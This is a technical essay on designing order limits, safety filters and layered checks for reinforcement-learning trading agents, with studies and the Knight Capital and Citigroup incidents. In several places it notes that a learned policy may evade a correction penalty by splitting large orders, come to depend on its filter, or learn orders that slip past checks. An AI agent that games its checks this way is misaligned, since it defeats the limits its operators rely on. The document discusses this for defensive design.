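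An agent that triggers hundreds of harmless rejections a day could lead the people who supervise it to miss a serious error, as a Citigroup trader in London did on May 2, 2022. The trader typed a figure into the wrong field and created an enormous basket of share orders. The system responded with 711 warnings in a single window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks that the trader could override, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) found that the trader overrode all the soft blocks without noticing the error. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders.

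### What rejections reveal

Rejected orders can show what a policy would do without the limit. If a policy trained without any check starts proposing 50,000 shares when it normally proposes 400, the market may differ from its training data, or its price feed may have failed. If engineers log each rejected order with the observation that led to it and the reason for the rejection, they can look for the cause before a similar error produces an order small enough to pass.

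An action mask removes this evidence because it prevents the policy from proposing forbidden orders. The network's scores for forbidden actions are a poor substitute, since training with a mask does not correct them. Silent clipping also hides the evidence unless the filter records both the original proposal and the executed order.

If a policy was trained with a check that clipped or rejected every order over 1,000 shares, orders for 1,100 and 50,000 shares earned the same reward throughout training, so the larger order doesn't indicate a stronger forecast. For such a policy, a change in how often it exceeds the limit is probably more informative than the amount by which it exceeds it.

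If a broker normally rejects 2 of every 1,000 orders from an agent, and rejects 200 after the firm retrains the policy, the firm has good reason to stop the agent and investigate, even though the broker blocked all 200. A fall from 200 to 2 is harder to interpret, because the new policy may place orders for fewer shares, or it may have learned to buy the same number in smaller orders. The firm can tell which only by comparing the total shares the agent buys before and after the change.

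## Training the policy with the external checks in place

A developer can prevent many rejections by training the policy against a copy of the checks used in live trading. The developer can also give the policy its remaining room under each limit as an input, penalise it for each order the checks change, or make the filter its last layer. These methods only change what the policy proposes, so the broker and the exchange must still enforce their limits.

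### Simulating the gateway

A simulated gateway applies the broker's and the exchange's rules to each order the policy proposes and returns a fill, a rejection or a smaller order. Its responses have to match those of the live gateway. If the simulator clips oversized orders to the limit but the live gateway rejects them, the live gateway may stop nearly every order the policy sends. The simulator also has to keep the same running totals as the live gateway. If the broker counts open orders towards a $100,000 credit threshold and the simulator counts only fills, the policy can learn to keep more orders open than the broker will accept.

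A policy can adapt to a filter just by training with it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated car learned to drift. The filter heavily changed the curves the policy proposed early in training but made fewer corrections later. *FAITH* (2026), a training method for systems with many variables, leaves safety out of the policy's reward and relies on training through the filter to adapt the policy. But training gives a policy no incentive to adapt if a clipped order earns as much reward as an allowed one.

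Developers therefore need to track rejected orders as well as profit during training. Saidd's currency-trading software tests the policy every 10,000 steps with random exploration switched off, and logs how often the policy chooses each action, how much it trades and when it runs out of margin. Developers could easily add a count of rejected orders by reason to such a log.

### Showing the agent its remaining allowance

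A simulated gateway is of limited use if the agent cannot observe what determines whether the gateway accepts an order. Suppose the credit threshold is $100,000 and the share trades at $50. Half the time the agent has used $50,000 of its credit and can buy 1,000 shares, and half the time it has used $75,000 and can buy 500. Each share bought earns 10 cents, and the gateway rejects any order that exceeds the remaining credit.

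If the observation omits the remaining credit, an order for 1,000 shares earns $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $50 on average. An order for 500 always passes and also earns $50, so the agent can average at most $50. If the observation includes the remaining credit, the agent can buy 1,000 shares when the credit covers them and 500 when it does not, for an average of $75.

The observation can also include the size of the last rejected order and why it was rejected, so that the policy can respond with a smaller order. The policy can learn to do this only if the simulator rejects orders during training.

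### Penalising each correction

A correction penalty reduces the reward according to how much the filter changed the action:

penalised reward = r − α · ‖a − ã‖²

Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the proposed action, ã is the executed action and α is a weight the developer chooses. The formula squares the difference, so it penalizes a large correction far more than a small one.

Suppose a filter cuts an order from 1,500 shares to 1,000, a correction of 500 shares. If the developer measures orders in hundreds of shares and sets α to $1, the penalty is 5² × $1 = $25. If the developer measured in single shares, the same weight would give $250,000, so the weight is only meaningful with its units. The table uses the same profit of 10 cents a share.

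| Proposed order | Executed order | Profit | Penalty | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | $100 | $1 | $99 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

With the penalty, a policy that proposes 1,500 shares gains about 10 cents for each share it takes off the proposal.

The penalty doesn't necessarily bring proposals under the cap. If the training software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100 shares, as in the previous section, a weight of $1 leaves the average proposal at about 1,086 shares. At that weight, small corrections cost so little that the policy accepts them to avoid buying too few shares. A weight of $10 brings the average down to about 977. If the developer then turns off the noise and connects both policies to a gateway that rejects orders above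 1,000 shares, the gateway rejects the first policy's orders and accepts the second's.

A rejection changes the calculation because no shares are executed. The correction for a 1,500-share order is then the full 1,500 shares, and the penalty is 15² × $1 = $225. This penalty pushes a policy that starts well above the cap toward smaller orders, which rejection alone did not. However, the penalty jumps at the cap, from zero for an order of 1,000 shares to about $100 for 1,001. A developer who knows the cap can avoid the jump by penalising only the shares above it.

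Trading researchers already tune penalties for other purposes. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), a simulator for training several high-frequency trading agents together, tested three penalty sizes for an agent that failed to complete its assigned trade by the end of an episode. Unlike that penalty, a penalty for corrected orders can be avoided by splitting a large order into smaller ones. An agent can still buy 1,500 shares without a penalty by placing three orders for 500 shares each, because none of them needs correction.

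### How a policy can come to depend on its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a simulated drone to measure the effect of training with a filter. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight path. At each of 250 steps it earned up to 1 point for staying close to the path, so the maximum return was 250. Constraints limited its position, speed and tilt. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking the constraints. The filter looked 20 steps ahead and changed an action as little as possible to keep the drone within its limits.

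The researchers trained one group of policies without the filter and another with filtered actions, a correction penalty and starting positions from which the filter could keep the drone safe. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting positions, both with and without the filter.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
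| No filter, 0.1 penalty for each violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the best policy trained with it beat the plain policy by 7%. The benefit of the filter itself is less certain, because a policy trained without it but penalized for breaking the constraints came within 2% of the best result, and returns for each version varied by about 14 points or more. On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, training with the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, but training with an ordinary violation penalty gave 311.7.

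Training with the filter also made the drone fly more smoothly. The policy trained without it kept proposing actions that would break the constraints, and the filter kept stopping them, so the controls jerked back and forth, or "chattered". A measure of chattering fell from 16.4 to 7.5 with a correction weight of 1 and to 3.8 with a weight of 10. This is probably the more useful result for trading, because a policy that keeps proposing blocked orders behaves in much the same way.

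With the filter off, the return of the policy trained with a weight of 1 dropped from 214.1 to 31.2. During training, the filter had corrected the policy's actions before the drone executed them, so training rewarded the corrected flight and never tested the raw actions on their own. The policy had learned to depend on the filter, much as Huang and Ontañón's agents came to depend on the mask they trained with. A weight of 10 penalized large corrections enough that the drone also flew well on the raw actions, on average. Even then, returns with the filter off varied by 50 points, and every version in the table broke the constraints. The plain policy was unsafe too, because it earned its return of 222.1 by flying through the forbidden area.

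The same dependence could appear in trading without anyone removing the filter. Suppose a policy trains with a filter that clips orders to 1,000 shares and learns to propose 3,000 whenever it wants to buy. If the firm later raises the cap to 5,000, the policy will buy 3,000 shares, although it never trained on the results of an order that large. A developer can check for this before raising the cap by recording the policy's unclipped proposals.

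In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) show that a policy trained with a safety filter can keep behaving safely without it. They trained a humanoid robot with a filter and an extra reward for safe actions, then switched the filter off and had the robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs. They removed the filter because a robot has little time and computing power for extra calculations. A trading firm has much less reason to do so, because comparing an order with a cap takes almost no time, and a policy that has learned to stay under the cap can still exceed it.

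### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

A developer can treat the filter as part of the simulated market or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the learning algorithm learns the filter's effect from the results. In the second, it calculates that effect directly.

As the previous section noted, the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is inside the policy or outside it. The proof by Markgraf and colleagues starts from the fact that, in both arrangements, the policy produces a raw action, the filter corrects it, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Only the boundary between agent and environment differs. For any policy with the filter inside, a developer can construct one with the filter outside that executes the same actions and therefore earns the same return.

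Policies can still learn differently under the two arrangements. Action aliasing, in which many proposals lead to the same executed action, did more harm to deterministic policies when the filter was inside the policy. Markgraf and colleagues tested the correction penalty above as a remedy when the filter was outside. They tried two other methods for the filter inside, because a penalty in the reward cannot restore the gradient that the projection removes.

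One method adds the squared correction directly to the training loss. This pulls a raw action back to the edge of the allowed set but doesn't account for later corrections. The other method trains a second critic to estimate all the future penalties a raw action will lead to. The difference would matter for a position limit. If an agent buys 1,000 shares at once and reaches its limit, the filter has to correct every further purchase, and the second critic can include those corrections in its estimate.

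The table gives average returns for deterministic policies on the four simulated tasks. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among the four penalty weights tested, and for the filter inside the policy, the better of the two methods.

| Task | Outside, no remedy | Outside, penalty | Inside, no remedy | Inside, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
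| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

With a remedy, the filter inside the policy went from worst to best on navigation and building energy. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results overstates how well both remedies work, and the returns varied widely, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

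The correction penalty had mixed results. In the drone task, a weight of 2 reduced the average number of corrections from 194 to 46 and improved the return. On the pendulum, where the filter was hardly needed, the same weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. The penalty can also increase the corrections it is meant to discourage. With a random policy on the navigation task, a weight of 1 raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2.

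Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble on the navigation task to a conflict between safety and performance, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. Trading under a size cap may well be similar, since the most profitable order is often the largest one allowed. A developer might start with a small weight and keep it only if rejections fall without a large loss of profit.

Training with the filter inside the policy took about 3 to 12 times as long, mainly because the software had to calculate how each correction would respond to a change in the raw action. The extra time rose with the complexity of the filter, so it would probably be small for a cap on one order and larger for limits that cover a whole portfolio. A firm can build only a copy of the broker's gateway into its policy, and that copy then acts as an internal limit.

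### How penalties can suppress a permitted order

A penalty for rejected orders can also make an agent less likely to place the same order when it is allowed. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues explain how this happens in policies that choose from a discrete set of actions (*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*).

Suppose a firm forbids selling shares it does not own, and the agent can place an order to sell 1,500 shares, intended for emergencies. Early in training, the agent rarely holds that many shares, so the simulated gateway rejects the order nearly every time. Each rejection lowers the score the policy network gives the order. The network uses the same weights for all situations, so the score also falls for situations where the agent holds 1,500 shares and needs to sell them. By the time the agent reaches such a situation, the policy may almost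 never choose the order.

Their bound on the probability of such an action is

π_T(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

Here a is the action, s\* is a state in which a is allowed but which the agent has not yet visited, n is the number of actions, and T is the number of training steps so far. K_T is the sum of the downward pushes over those steps. A push is larger when the learning rate is higher, when the agent chooses the forbidden action more often, when that action does worse than average, and when the network represents the visited states and s\* similarly. With four actions, the probability of choosing a in s\* starts at 1/4. Once K_T reaches 5, it is at most 0.0017, or about one choice in 600.

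The theorem requires that the forbidden action be strictly worse than the best allowed one in every state the agent visits, and that the network's representation of s\* overlap with its representation of the visited states. It also assumes that these representations stay fixed during training, which is not true of most neural networks.

Penalties matter in trading because of the first condition. Without a penalty, a rejected order has the same result as holding, so it is not strictly worse when holding is the best choice. A penalty makes it worse in every state, so training never stops lowering the probability that the policy chooses it. Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random prevents that probability from reaching zero, but it also slows learning.

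One test of this used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, including one for descending a staircase that works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing that action on a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it remained between about 50% and 100%. The unmasked agent eventually recovered, so it mainly lost training time.

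A mask prevents the suppression, but then the agent depends on having the mask in live use. Their remedy, feasibility classification, trains the network to predict which actions are allowed while a true mask controls its choices. The training puts most weight on predictions that would change the agent's behaviour if they were wrong. These are the results for the largest network in Craftax:

| Training | Score with true mask | Score with predicted mask or none |
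|---|---|---|
| No mask | — | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predictor | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The agent scored 43.2 with its predicted mask, almost the same as the 43.9 scored by the agent trained without a mask. Replacing the true mask with the predicted one still lowered the agent's score by 5.6 points, or more than a tenth.

A trading firm could use such a predictor for limits that it cannot calculate itself, such as a broker's undisclosed thresholds. The training data would be poorer, because a broker's log covers only the orders the agent sent, whereas the game supplied the correct answer for every action in every state. The broker can still reject an order that the predictor wrongly allows, but nothing corrects the predictor when it wrongly forbids one, and the agent may then fail to sell when it needs to.

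### The case for relying on outside limits

All these remedies add complexity, and there is a good argument that most of them aren't needed for performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed behind the same filter can do as well as the best policy that obeys the constraints, even if the reward includes no penalty and the policy has no information about the filter.

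The theorem requires a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the largest set of states from which the agent can always avoid the failures that must never happen.

With such a filter, every training run that starts in the safe set stays there. An algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges in the filtered one. Finally, if training brings the policy within ε of the best return possible in the filtered environment, the executed actions satisfy

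V_exec(s) ≥ V\*(s) − ε

for every state s in the safe set, where V_exec is the expected return of the executed actions and V\* is the highest expected return of any policy that never risks a failure. As training improves and ε shrinks to zero, the filter costs nothing.

The central step of the proof can be illustrated with a single limit of 1,000 shares per order. The agent may propose anything from zero to 50,000 shares, but the filter keeps the executed order between zero and 1,000. The agent can also get any order in that range by proposing it, so the best result it can achieve through the filter is the same as the best result within the limit. In the proof, each reward is credited to the proposed action, which avoids the problem that Langlois and Everitt found when Q-learning credits the executed one.

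Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal among obstacles and circling quickly inside a walled area. One filter checked each action by simulating what would follow, with a fallback that could bring the car to a stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs on each task, and its returns matched or exceeded those of two methods that trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of those methods.

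This is strong evidence that a filter need not reduce performance, but it doesn't show that the policy will stop proposing forbidden actions. Under the theorem, a policy can be optimal even if it always proposes 1,500 shares and relies on the filter to cut them to 1,000. The theorem's reward also depends only on the executed action, so it leaves out any direct harm from a rejected message, such as using up part of a message limit.

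### Where a real gateway differs from a perfect filter

Under the theorem, the policy needs no information about the filter, but the developer still needs an accurate copy of the filter for training. A trading firm may not know all of its broker's thresholds. Suppose the developer assumes a cap of 1,000 shares and the real cap is 800. If the policy always proposes 1,000, the broker rejects every order and the agent earns nothing. If the developer assumes 800 and the real cap is 1,000, the agent earns $80 an order instead of $100. Guessing low is therefore much safer when the threshold is uncertain.

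The developer can ask the broker for the order-size cap or estimate it from past orders. If the broker accepted an order for 700 shares and rejected one for 900 as too large, the cap at that time was between those sizes. Before live use, the developer can run the finished policy against simulated gateways with different caps to measure how much a wrong estimate would reduce its performance.

The theorem also requires the filter to stay the same over time. A credit check may accept an order at 10 a.m. and reject the same order at 11 a.m. because the customer has used more credit. The filter is still the same, and the agent can handle the different results if its observation includes the remaining credit. But a broker's employee changes the filter by raising the threshold from $100,000 to $500,000 for the morning and restoring it at noon. A policy trained only with the higher threshold may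 spend the afternoon sending orders that the broker rejects.

To prepare the agent for changes to the threshold, the developer can vary it during training and include its current value in the observation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly varied a simulated drone's behaviour before flying the real one. If the broker does not report a change, the agent can infer it only from which orders are accepted or rejected. A soft block is even harder to simulate because the result depends on an employee's judgement and how long they take to decide.

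Gateways also usually reject a forbidden order instead of replacing it with a smaller one. Rejection can still meet the definition of a perfect filter if sending no order is always safe, as it is when the only rule is a maximum order size. It does not meet the definition when the danger comes from a position the agent already holds, as when a 1,000-share cap blocks the sale of 1,500 shares in a falling market. The theorem would require the filter to allow that sale, or to substitute another safe action if the sale were unsafe.

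The hardest assumption to meet is that the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next in the market do not change over time. Markets change as companies, regulations and other traders do, so a policy that was nearly optimal on last year's data may not be this year. The theorem also assumes that the policy acts on the full state, but a trading agent does not observe other traders' plans.

Other traders may also learn to exploit the agent's habits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, point out that the guarantee does not carry over directly to competition, because each player's results and safety depend on the other's strategy. They prove a version for two players with opposite interests, each behind a perfect filter. If the two policies are in equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. In simulated games between four-legged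 robots, their method won more often than eight alternatives. This result does not cover markets either, because a market has many traders with different limits, and their interests are not simply opposed.

A developer can test for some of this by letting other agents learn in the same simulator. *JaxMARL-HFT* trains one agent that completes a large trade alongside another that continually offers to buy and sell, so each faces a market that changes as the other learns. Adding a simulated gateway to this setup would show whether a policy stays within its limits as the other agent adapts, although a market with two learning agents is much simpler than a real one.

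## Which failures each layer catches

Any single limit can fail, so a firm that has trained its policy against a simulated gateway still needs several real limits. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025) discuss the idea for AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, and stress that it works only if the protections fail in different circumstances. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent. If their failures always coincide, they will all fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single protection would.

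### The arithmetic of two layers

If an internal limit and a broker's check each miss 1% of bad orders, and their misses are independent, then 1% × 1% = 0.01% of bad orders, or one in 10,000, will get past both.

Now let a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a wrong position record. With m for the miss rate and β for the shared fraction, the chance that both layers miss a bad order is

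βm + ((1 − β)m)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

This is about 11 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The table adds a third layer with the same miss rate and shared cause.

| Shared fraction β | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 20% | 0.206% | 0.200% |

The third layer helps very little at any of these shared fractions above zero. Halving β from 10% to 5% helps far more than adding another check that uses the same data.

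Measured values of β come from other industries. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values between 11% and 20% for equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, where an earlier handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. These figures are for items of the same type. An action mask and a broker's gateway are less alike than two shutdown valves, so β for trading checks could be lower, but there seems to be no published estimate.

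Two layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because the same orders are hard for both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula of this kind for software that AI models write and test. Applied to two order checks, it is

P(both miss) = m₁ · m₂ + Cov(m₁(x), m₂(x)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average miss rates, and m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the chances that each layer misses a bad order of type x. Suppose 2% of bad orders belong to large purchases that an agent has split up. Each layer misses half of these, independently, and catches everything else. Both layers still have an average miss rate of 1%, but together they miss 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of bad orders, 50 times the figure for independent layers.

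A learned policy could make this worse. Training against a copy of the checks removes the bad orders that the checks catch and leaves the ones they allow. A miss rate measured with random typing errors may then be much lower than the rate for the policy's own bad orders.

Ghanem also proposes measuring independence instead of assuming it, by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the layers were independent. A firm could do this by sending deliberately bad orders through test copies of both layers. Out of 100,000 such orders, it would expect both layers to miss about 10 if they were independent, and about 108 in the example with a shared fraction of 10%.

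### What the layers may share

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure as one with a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is how the cause reaches each component. In trading, the most obvious coupling mechanism is the position record. If the mask and the safety filter in the firm's order system read the same faulty database, both will allow orders that take the agent over its limit. The broker's gateway keeps its own count of the orders it has passed, so this error does not affect it.

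A faulty price feed can cause checks at both a firm and its broker to fail, because the two may buy the same data from one vendor. If the feed freezes at $50 while the share falls to $40, both will treat a bid at $50 as normal. A shared configuration file can have a similar effect inside the firm. If someone types a limit of 5,000 instead of 500 and both the mask and the filter load it, the filter will approve the orders that the mask should have removed.

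One setting can switch off several checks at once. In January 2021, staff at Citigroup's London trading business asked to have checks that another system already performed removed from an order router. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a software bug meant that this also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, and generated 1,066,493 orders before staff cancelled the trade. The bank's monitoring staff had received no alerts because one of the disabled checks was supposed to produce them.

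Layers can also fail together because the people who write the checks make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A risk policy that limits orders to "500" without specifying shares or lots could mislead two teams in the same way.

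Using different AI models to write the mask and the filter only partly prevents shared mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. A firm that has one coding model write both its mask and its filter should therefore expect some of the same mistakes in both.

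A second version is still useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Layered order checks have the further advantage that one working layer is enough to stop a bad order, whereas a vote needs a majority of the programs to be right.

### Five failures, one at a time

The table uses the limits from the earlier examples. The internal limits are 500 shares per order and a position of 1,000 shares. The broker's gateway allows 1,000 shares per order, five identical orders per second and $100,000 of credit. The exchange has a 5% collar, and the share trades at $50.

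| Failure | Internal limit | Broker | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy has learned to trade at a loss in small orders | Caps the position only | Allows | Allows |
| The mask reads a position stuck at zero | Allows | **Stops** the fifth order | Allows |
| Code after the policy turns 500 shares into 50,000 | Allows (acts too early) | **Stops** | Allows |
| The broker's size cap is 100,000 by mistake | **Stops** orders above 500 | Allows | Allows |
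| Ten agents try to buy 1,000 shares each | Allows | **Stops** at 2,000 in total | Allows |

The harmful habit in the first row is the hardest to catch. An agent might buy 500 shares after every sharp rise and sell them a few minutes later for 20 cents less per share. It loses $100 each time but never holds more than 500 shares, so checks on order size, price and position wouldn't catch it. The firm needs a limit on accumulated losses. A $1,000 limit, for example, would stop the agent after 10 rounds. Such a limit acts only after the firm has lost money, so it complements the other checks but can't replace them.

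In the second row, the mask calculates correctly from bad data. It repeatedly allows 500 shares until the broker's credit threshold stops the agent when it holds 2,000 shares, twice its internal limit. A second check inside the firm would help only if it used a different record, such as the broker's reports of fills.

The mask can't catch the third failure because it acts before the code that causes the problem. The broker's size cap rejects the order for 50,000 shares. If the faulty code instead repeats the correct 500-share order every two seconds, the size and repetition checks allow each order, and only the credit threshold stops them. Reaching a $50 million threshold would take 2,000 orders and more than an hour. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, recommends "localized pre-trade risk controls,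 not credit controls" as the main protection against system errors.

A mistaken limit at the broker can go unnoticed for months. While the internal limit works, no order exceeds 500 shares, so nobody learns that the broker would accept 100,000. The mistake matters only when something else fails. Even then, another check in the same gateway may stop a large order. An order for 50,000 shares, for example, is worth $2.5 million, far above the $100,000 credit threshold. Test orders can reveal the mistake earlier.

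When several agents trade, the broker's credit threshold is only a backup to a joint limit in the firm's order system, because the agents may use more than one broker.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, the broker whose router could not detect when orders had been filled, accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the parent) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was due to start on August 1, 2012.

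According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was full, and had not retested the function. In July 2012, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

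When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending child orders without counting the fills. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

| Check | What happened |
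|---|---|
| Controls on orders before they reached the router | Did not stop the parent orders, which were genuine |
| Cap on an order's price, 9.5% from the best quote | Did not apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Absent |
| $2 million position limit on the account that received the unmatched trades | Exceeded, but could not stop orders |
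| Firm-wide capital threshold that blocks orders | Absent |
| Screen showing positions after trades | Showed large positions, but had no automatic alerts, did not display limits and ran late |
| Automated error emails | 97 sent before the market opened; nobody acted on them |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a hard limit of that size could have stopped the router almost at once.

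The controls before the router could not catch the fault because it occurred after them. An action mask has the same weakness, and so does a safety filter if later code can still create or multiply orders. At least one check has to run after the last code that can change an order. Knight was the broker, so its customers' orders did not pass through another firm's gateway that might have provided this check.

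Staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. The SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule ended in a $12 million penalty for the firm.

### Citigroup, May 2022

The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings on May 2, 2022, had meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a set of orders in many stocks that trade together. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the resulting basket of 349 orders was worth $444 billion.

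The trader checked the basket's value on one part of the screen. The index price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. The missing data also weakened a warning about the basket's total value, which listed the figure as not found. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not use them.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice list the checks in detail.

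| Check | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on each stock order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | **Stopped** 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Hard block on the basket's total value | None in London; $4 billion in New York | Absent |
| Hard block on size relative to the stock's daily volume | None for this route; 95% for another | Absent |
| Soft block on the basket's total value | $100 million | Fired; trader overrode it |
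| Soft blocks on each stock order | $50 million or 30% of daily volume | Fired; trader overrode them |
| Final confirmation | Showed about $196 billion | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | — | **Stopped** 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Alerts for large orders | $25 million each | 284 alerts; staff did not escalate them |
| Four controls during trading, including one on price moves | 15% for price moves | **Suspended** 242 orders worth $163 billion |

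The remaining 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, kept running until the trader cancelled everything at 9:10 a.m., about 14 minutes after submitting the basket. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares excluding the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid fines of about £61.6 million to the two regulators.

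The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they limited only individual orders. A basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion without breaching the $2 billion limit on each order. Similarly, ten agents can each stay within their own limits and together exceed the firm's. The FCA found that either of the two missing hard blocks would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a block on basket value since 2013. Within two weeks of the incident, the bank added both blocks in London and cut the limit on each order to $250 million.

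The control on price moves suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The algorithm that carried out the sales was meant to get a good price, but it also limited the damage by spreading the orders over the trading day. Only a small part of the $189 billion it received had reached the market when the trader cancelled.

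Monitoring added little protection. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The PRA also criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time, which could not show how a bad order would pass from one to the next.

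### What carries over to a learned policy

A conventional program caused the Knight failure and a person's typing error caused the Citigroup one, so neither is evidence of how often a learned policy will fail. The findings about the checks should still apply, because a gateway treats an order the same way whatever produced it. A limit that can't block orders would not stop a learned policy, just as it did not stop Power Peg, and a cap on each order does not limit the total.

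Citigroup's basket was more than 7,000 times too large, an error that a well-chosen hard block can easily catch. A policy trained with such blocks may fail differently, and is more likely to do damage through many orders of normal size.

A person also ended the Citigroup incident. The trader expected a separate risk screen to show a large positive exposure, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. An agent trading alone may have nobody checking such a screen. The firm can automate a similar check by calculating the position the agent's approved orders should have produced and stopping the agent if the broker's record shows a different one.

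### Setting thresholds so that a rejection is an alarm

In the running example, the broker never receives an order above 500 shares while the internal limit works. If the broker rejects an order for exceeding its 1,000-share cap, the fault is therefore inside the firm, in the mask, the settings it reads or the code after it. The firm can treat a single such rejection as an alarm and have its order system stop the agent, cancel its open orders and keep it stopped until an authorised person restarts it.

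If the limits are reversed, with 1,000 shares inside the policy and 500 at the broker, the mask allows orders of 501 to 1,000 shares that the broker rejects. An agent that sends 10,000 orders a day, 2% of them in that range, gets 200 rejections on a normal day. A faulty order for 50,000 shares adds only one more. A rule that halted the agent at the first rejection would stop it every morning.

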